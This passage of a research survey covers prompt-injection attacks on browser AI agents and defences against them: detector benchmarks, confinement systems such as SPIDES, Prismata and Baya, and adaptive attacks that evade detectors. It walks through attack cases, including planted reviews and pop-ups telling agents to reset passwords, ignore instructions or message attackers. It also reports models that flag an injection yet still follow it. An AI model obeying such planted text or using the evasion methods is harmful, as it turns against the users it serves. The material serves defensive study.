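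Suppose the user wants the earbuds only if the latest review is favourable. The agent can ask a quarantined model to judge the review, but SPIDES hides the verdict too. The agent has to reveal the verdict to act on it, and SPIDES then treats everything the agent does as possibly influenced by a stranger, so it asks the user for approval when the agent tries to click the buy button. With UCM, the agent would see the verdict and could buy the earbuds without asking.

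The rules for each kind of action are:

- **Reading a page:** SPIDES always allows it.
- **Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site:** SPIDES allows it only if no untrusted text has influenced the agent or the input. The user may have an account there, so a click could spend money or delete something.
- **Filling in a form without submitting it, or acting on an untrusted site:** SPIDES allows it if no untrusted text has had any influence, or if all the data involved may go to that site.
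- **Running code in the page:** SPIDES always blocks it.

The user decides about any action that breaks the second or third rule.

#### Results on 28 linked websites

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Twenty-nine of the attacks came through user-generated content, and the rest came through hostile sites or embedded frames. Fifty attacks used commands, and the other six planted false data.

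For the attacks that used commands, the researchers assumed that the model had no resistance and replaced its next actions with the attacker's as soon as it read the planted command. These attacks therefore test how well the rules work when the model fails. The models made their own decisions in the false-data attacks.

The table gives the range across five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. SOPGuard is a defence that prompts for approval when data moves from one site to another.

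| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58–96% | 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53–73% | 58–93% |
| UCM | 5–7% | 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67–86% |

UCM stopped every command but let through 43 to 63 percent of the false-data attacks. Six attacks are too few for a precise rate, but they confirm that a false value can pass through a permitted answer. UCM also completed fewer tasks here than its developers' results suggest, partly because this version could not return text even with the user's approval.

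SPIDES's result of zero in the attack tests depends on an ideal simulated user, which refused every request that the attacker had influenced. A real user might well refuse an unexpected money transfer, but a shopper asked to approve an ordinary purchase cannot tell that the favourable review behind it is false.

People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a discussion among web developers, one participant calls confirmation fatigue "the single biggest problem" with relying on human approval. SPIDES also cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent.

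Either system could have stopped the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet if Reddit had labelled its comments. But Comet's user wanted a summary, and UCM cannot return one without approval. With SPIDES, the quarantined model could write the summary and the agent could pass it to the user without reading it. An attacker could still put a false recommendation in the summary, but could not use it to send the agent to Gmail.

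### An attacker with an account on the same site

Rules that cover only data moving between sites miss leaks within one site, as the GitHub cases showed. In a similar attack in MicroNet, a direct message on a social network contains instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same network. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs with SOPGuard.

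SPIDES stopped all 25 by hiding the message and by applying its rule about clicks, which did not let an agent influenced by a stranger press the button that saves changes. Its rule about data did not account for the profile being public. That rule would have let the agent type the address into the profile, because SPIDES records websites as recipients, not individual accounts, and the social network already had permission to receive the address.

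That protection would fail on a page that publishes text as the user types. SPIDES assumes that filling in a form has no serious effect until someone submits it, but many shared documents save every keystroke. If an agent revealed a stranger's text and obeyed a command in it, the agent could type private data from one of the user's files into a document that the attacker has open on the same site. SPIDES would allow this because the data never leaves the site, and the attacker would need only an ordinary account to read it.

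Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that SPIDES cannot distinguish all recipients within one site. A platform knows which accounts can open each document, so it could in principle supply more precise labels. That would take more work than marking every comment as untrusted, because the list of permitted readers changes whenever someone shares a document.

### Why sites might or might not supply labels

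Site owners know best which parts of their pages other people wrote. Nikolić and colleagues note that OpenAI already asks sites to add accessibility tags so that its Atlas browser can use them more reliably, and sites could add trust labels at the same time. A shop might also want to label its reviews so that they don't become known as a way to hijack customers' agents. The W3C discussion mentions rel="nofollow", an older label for links, as a possible precedent. Sites had their own reason to adopt it, because it made comment spam less rewarding.

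Other sites have reasons to label content dishonestly. In W3C's discussion, one participant said that a publisher that does not want AI systems to read its articles would mark them all as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. TIME sells advertisements aimed at AI agents, which shows that a reputable site can have a financial reason to influence them.

Another participant argued that labels which only steer agents away from content are not a problem, even if a site misuses them. But a third pointed out that a shop could label its real price unsafe and show agents a higher one marked as safe, and a user who never opened the page would not find out.

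Marketplaces face a harder choice, because sellers write the listings that agents need to read. Nikolić and colleagues treat a shop's official listings as trusted but Booking.com listings, which property owners write, as untrusted. If a marketplace labels its listings untrusted, agents that use UCM cannot read the descriptions and may shop elsewhere. If it labels them trusted, any seller can address the agent directly, and a false claim that a rival's product has been discontinued reaches the model as though the marketplace had vouched for it.

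Even a site willing to label its content has to keep the labels up to date. UCM and SPIDES both treat unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy. If a developer adds a comment box and forgets to label it, human visitors won't see a difference, but agents will read every comment in it as the site's own words.

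## Filtering and confinement by the agent itself

An agent's developer can protect it even on sites that don't label their content. One method is a detector, a classifier that can check everything the agent is about to read for injections. Another is confinement, which uses rules enforced outside the model to hide untrusted content or limit what the agent may do. Confinement can stop an attack that nobody has seen before because, unlike a detector, it doesn't have to recognise the attack, but it may also take away abilities that the user's task needs.

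### How detectors work

The simplest detector is a general model asked whether a text contains a malicious instruction. PromptArmor uses GPT-4o in this way. Known-answer detection instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. DataSentinel uses the same method, but its model was trained against a simulated attacker that was learning to evade detection. Other detectors, such as Meta's PromptGuard, are small models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text.

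*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on attacks against web agents. The attacks included 84 planted comments and issues from WASP, and 31 malicious emails and chat messages. An account holder could have written any of these.

| Detector | Planted comments caught | Malicious emails and messages caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 54.8% | 0.2% |
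| DataSentinel | 0% | 38.7% | 2.0% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Alarm if any of five detectors flags the text | 60.7% | 71.0% | 2.5% |

The best detector missed about four in ten of the planted comments, even though every one contained an explicit command. Rewriting the comments to remove the command but keep its purpose cut PromptArmor's detection rate from 70 to 36 percent. GPT-4o did better when it looked at a screenshot of the whole page, catching 93 percent of WASP's attacks and flagging 0.3 percent of harmless screenshots.

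Training on one kind of attack may not help with others. One classifier at first caught none of the attack comments in WASP. After training on half of the collection, it caught 90 percent of the comments in the other half, but it still caught none of the attacks from other sources.

Small false-alarm rates also add up. The combined detectors flagged 2.5 percent of harmless comments, and the test pages had an average of 6.7 comments each. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 15.5 percent of harmless pages would trigger at least one alarm. For a product page with forty reviews, the same calculation gives:

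1 − (1 − 0.0248)^40 ≈ 63%

An agent that refused to use any flagged page would be nearly useless for shopping. If it removed only the flagged reviews, it would lose about one genuine review per page, which most shoppers would accept.

### Detectors trained for browser agents

Perplexity trained its BrowseSafe detector for the kind of pages a browser agent reads. *BrowseSafe* describes a collection of 14,719 sample pages, modelled on content that a working agent had retrieved. The researchers inserted invented attacks into some pages. They also gave every page harmless text that resembled an attack, so a detector couldn't do well just by reacting to suspicious words.

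The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that BrowseSafe's detection rate fell to 76 percent for multilingual attacks. Injections hidden in a page's code were easier to detect than those in visible places such as footers. This favors attackers who post through user accounts, since most of what they write is visible. According to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, researchers at the security company Lasso reached a 36 percent bypass rate within hours using standard techniques.

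In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 177,000 examples. They built imitation email, chat, shopping and social media sites and planted attacks in the comments, posts and messages. They also added pop-ups, banners and similar elements to copies of real pages. The harmless examples had ordinary text in the same places.

The table compares WARD's smaller version with other detectors. The new test pages come from sites that were not in WARD's training data, and the last column is derived from each detector's accuracy and detection rate on those pages.

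| Detector | WASP attacks caught | Attacks caught on new test pages | Harmless test pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD | 100% | 99.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92.1% | 5.1% |
| PromptArmor | 98.8% | 53.3% | 44.7% |
| BrowseSafe | 66.7% | 19.4% | 0% |

A detector's score can depend heavily on the test. PromptArmor flagged almost none of the harmless comments in WAInjectBench but nearly half of the harmless pages here, perhaps because it had to classify whole pages instead of short texts. WARD's result on the new pages probably overstates its accuracy, because the same process produced the training and test attacks.

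WARD also raised few false alarms during ordinary browsing. It flagged 0.26 percent of 7,605 steps on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which researchers test agents. Another detector flagged 13 percent of the same steps.

A detector built on a language model reads the same planted text as the agent, so an attacker can target it too. Cao and colleagues added fake verdicts that the page was harmless to the attacks, in the format the detector uses. When the fake verdict was in the page's code, WARD caught only 38 percent of WASP's attacks without training against this trick, and all of them with that training.

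#### Real attacks and false alarms

Most of the attacks in BrowseSafe++ came from real websites. Chen and colleagues paired each attacked page with a clean copy, so a detector could not tell the two apart by topic or layout. The table shows results for detectors that read the page's code, with detection rates calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
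|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on this benchmark | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is far smaller than the other three models and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. But its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4 percent when it read the same pages as Markdown, a plain-text format.

The way the researchers found these attacks also gives some idea of how common false alarms are in actual use. Perplexity's agent ran a classifier and a list of 25 suspicious patterns on the pages it read. The researchers collected 1.09 million different pages that either had flagged. Three AI models then checked these pages and found a working injection in only 5.3 percent. A browser that blocked every flagged page would therefore have blocked mostly harmless ones, though a first filter may be meant to flag too much.

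A model can recognise an attack and still follow it. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify each attacked page and, separately, carry out a task on it. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack in the classification task. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20 percent of pages, compared with 2 percent for GPT-5.5. Another model judged whether the agent had followed the injection, which is a looser test than whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Developers can therefore stop some attacks by running detection as a separate step and acting on the result, even with the same model.

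### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop injections, others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. For most of them, the reported attack success rate had originally been close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

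Like MUZZLE, the automated attacks used the result of each attempt to write a better one. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting, one of the defences in the LLMail-Inject email contest. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting.

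Another defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model doesn't lose track of it. This failed against one attack because the attack presented its malicious steps as part of the request, describing them as a check the agent had to complete first.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. An account holder usually has fewer resources and needs a copy of the defence to practise on, but that copy may be free. TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing* reports that anyone can download the BrowseSafe detector and run it on their own computer. This helps other developers protect their agents, but it also lets an attacker test a review against the detector before posting it.

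WARD, one of the newer attempts to solve this problem, is a detector trained against an automated attacker. The attacker kept rewriting injections to get past the detector, using notes on what had worked before. The researchers then trained the detector on the successful injections and repeated the cycle. In the final test, an attacker with ten attempts got past WARD in at most 5.6 percent of cases.

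That attacker used the same method as in training, so a test with a different method is more informative. Cao and colleagues ran such a test with 1,700 adaptive attacks from another research group's system, in tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. About 3 percent succeeded against WARD, compared with 46 percent against DataSentinel and 92 percent against both PromptArmor and PromptGuard. This is good evidence that training against adaptive attacks helps, but a patient attacker might still get past WARD. The successful teams in LLMail-Inject needed hundreds of attempts to get past the strongest single defence.

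The attacker's goal also matters. In BrowseSafe++, attacks that an automated attacker had revised against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 41 percent of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, and 8 percent when they had to change something on a site or in an app. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81 and 29 percent. Confinement can block many changes to sites and apps, such as an unwanted message or a new password, but it does much less to prevent a wrong answer.

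### Prismata

To confine a browser agent, a developer has to know what each click does. A command to click element 101 could buy a bow tie, post a reply or delete an account, depending on the page. A model that reads the whole page to work this out also reads any text an attacker has posted there. Villa and colleagues designed Prismata (July 2026) to avoid this by showing a model only a small part of the page for each decision.

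In the DOM, a page's tree of elements, a settings button might sit inside an account menu, which sits inside the page header. Prismata works on this tree before the agent sees the page:

1. **Does the button belong to the task?** For each button, link or form field, a model sees the user's request and the chain of elements leading to that item from the top of the page. A review elsewhere on the page is not in the chain, so it cannot influence the decision.
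2. **Who supplied this part of the page?** Another check moves down the tree and labels each element as the work of the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an outsider such as an advertiser. The model sees only the element and those above it.
3. **What does the agent need to read?** A model that sees only the user's request decides which of these sources the task requires. Cancelling a subscription, for example, shouldn't require any reviews.
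4. **Enforcement.** Ordinary code removes the content the agent doesn't need. It leaves other strangers' content readable but not clickable, and disables buttons outside the task. It also checks every action before the browser carries it out.

The check in step 2 uses a rule from the Biba model, a 1977 scheme for protecting the integrity of computer systems. At each level down the tree, trust can stay the same or fall, but never rise. Once Prismata has labelled a section as reviews, it cannot treat anything inside that section as coming from the site's developer. The label usually comes before any planted text, because developers put a heading such as "Reviews" or a descriptive name in the code above the reviews. If steps 1 and 2 give different results for a button, the stricter one applies.

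#### Alice's bow tie

Suppose Alice asks her agent to order a bow tie, and an attacker, Eve, has posted a review on the product page telling the agent to reset Alice's password. The settings button is in a different branch of the tree from the review, so the model that evaluates the button isn't shown Eve's review. The model determines that ordering a bow tie doesn't require account settings, and Prismata disables the button.

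Eve's review is also meant to make the agent send a direct message. The chain leading to the message button passes through a profile section containing user-supplied text, so a model judging the whole chain could read something planted there. But the developer named the section "user-profile" in the code, above the user's text, and Prismata recognises that name and restricts the section before reading further. Even if the agent then read and believed all of Eve's review, it would have no working button for either action.

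Eve could still misuse the buttons and fields that Alice's task needs. The agent has to fill in an order form, so a review might lead it to order three bow ties or enter a different delivery address, as planted reviews did in StakeBench. Prismata would probably leave the address field enabled at checkout, because a genuine order may require it.

#### How often both checks are exposed

Prismata's protection is weakest when planted text lies on the chain leading to a button and nothing above it reveals that a stranger wrote it. Villa and colleagues used their survey of third-party content to estimate how common this is:

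| Paths to third-party content | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90,408 | 100% |
| Led to something the agent could click or fill in | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| Also had no warning sign above the content | 94 | 0.10% |
| The same, excluding ordinary links | 15 | 0.017% |

The counts exclude links because following a link to another page on the same well-built site doesn't change anything. Language models labelled the pages, so the counts depend partly on their judgement. The shares also describe an average page, but an attacker who knew that an agent used Prismata could search for the few sites with this weakness and post there.

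#### Test results

The main tests used an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini and three kinds of pop-up. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the pop-up.

| What the pop-up did | Success without Prismata | Success with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| Claimed the task was complete | 92.5% | 0% |
| Told the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 85.5% | 0.7% |

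With no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 29.9 to 26.6 percent, a drop of about one ninth. Under attack, it rose from 4.5 to 23.0 percent.

These results provide little evidence about attacks in comments, because account holders usually can't create pop-ups. WASP's planted posts and issues were a weak test of Prismata, since only one of 42 attacks worked without it and none worked with it. The case that Prismata protects against account holders therefore rests mostly on its design and the survey of pages.

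Prismata also needs many extra model calls. Fees for 20 test tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused its decisions about similar pages. The total duration of the model calls grew about two and a half times, although some ran at the same time. Prismata works only on text, so an agent that looks at screenshots can still see an instruction that an attacker has put in a product photograph.

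### Writing the plan before reading the page

With Prismata, the model still chooses each action after reading any text by strangers that the task requires. Piet and colleagues argue that web agents should write a complete program before visiting the site. A program to buy the best-rated headphones under $200 would search the shop, remove any that cost $200 or more, sort the rest by rating and add the first to the cart. A review could change the rating that the program reads, but could not add a step that sends a message.

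Some programs need a model to interpret text while they run, for instance to decide whether a review is negative. This model has no tools and can return only a value, like the quarantined model in Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), but a planted review could still mislead it.

Six annotators judged whether someone could write a program for each of 860 WebArena tasks in advance, assuming each site offered a complete set of documented functions. They concluded that 81 percent of the tasks needed no model at run time, 19 percent needed one to interpret text, and none required a new plan partway through. WebArena has no tasks such as "read my emails and do what they ask", where the plan depends on what strangers wrote. People ask agents to handle their inboxes, so the benchmark probably makes planning ahead look more widely applicable than it is.

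#### Earlier designs

CaMeL, an earlier system, also fixes its plan in advance. It was designed for agents with tools such as "send email", whose effects are clear from their names, whereas the effect of a click varies.

A later design for agents that control a computer keeps the plan fixed but uses a second model to find each button on the screen. Piet and colleagues point out that misleading content could make this model choose the wrong place to click, which would change what the agent does even though the plan stays the same. They therefore want sites to provide functions with defined effects, such as "add to cart".

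#### Baya

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Baya that works this way. The test sites offered only some of the functions Baya needed, so the researchers wrote the rest by hand. The forum's own functions, for example, were enough for only a third of its tasks.

Baya's model writes a Python program from the user's request and a catalogue of the site's functions. It tests the program on made-up data, without access to the site. A separate process then runs the program on the real site. If the program fails, the model may revise it up to three times, but it receives only a limited error message, because a message that quoted a comment would give the attacker a way to influence the revised program.

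The table compares Baya with two agents that choose one step at a time, and with UCM, which the researchers tested only on GitLab.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Began a WASP attack | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, with the same functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
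| UCM | 75.3% | 0% | $4.01 | 469 seconds |

The attack figures count attacks that agents began, but the step-by-step agents rarely finished them. Only one combination of agent, model and site completed any, at a rate of 5.6 percent. If only completed attacks matter, Baya's advantage over current models is smaller than the table suggests. But that advantage doesn't depend on the model failing partway through an attack or abandoning it, which often protected agents in WASP's original tests.

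Unlike Prismata, Baya completed more ordinary tasks than the undefended agents, partly because writing a program with clear functions is easier than finding the right button. The gain depended on the model and the site. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the step-by-step agent with the same functions did better than Baya on both shopping sites. On the forum in the WASP tests, Baya with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61 percent of the users' tasks, while the browser-only agent completed all of them.

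Only 11 of 627 programs called a language model while running, so a planted comment rarely reached one. Chow and colleagues do not claim to prevent steering. If a seller's false statement changes a value the program uses, Baya will carry out the intended steps for the wrong product.

The greatest obstacle is the handmade set of functions. The researchers built it for four test sites, and someone would have to update it whenever a site changed. A model could build the functions by exploring a site, but it might read a planted review. Piet and colleagues warn that such a review could make a function that fetches reviews also send data to the attacker. Every later program that used the function would then send data to the attacker too, even though the program's author had never seen the review.

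### Protections in current browser products

Companies that sell browser agents combine several partial defences. According to TechDefused, Perplexity scans raw web content with BrowseSafe, limits what the agent's tools may do by default and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. According to the *BrowseSafe* paper, two competitors had also disclosed defences by late 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in web pages and tool results, and prevented live connections after tool calls to limit leaks. Anthropic combined training with detection and a response to detected attacks.

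User confirmation can catch actions that are plainly out of place, but not an ordinary purchase that a planted review has influenced. It also failed to stop Zenity's email attack on Claude in Chrome.

Companies' latest published attack rates can't be used to rank their products, because the tests differed. Anthropic's rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 includes the company's extra safeguards, and OpenAI's score of above 97 percent for GPT-5.6 covers developer tools as well as browsing. Chen and colleagues measured a rate of 31 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 with no separate detector and up to 64 attempts per case. Opus 5's rate fell from 3.8 percent to zero once Anthropic added its classifiers, which suggests that filters outside the model stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed.

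Rates for injections are also a poor guide to false reviews, which usually pass detectors because they contain no command. In Zendel and colleagues' tests, Comet resisted every injection but often acted on a false safety warning.
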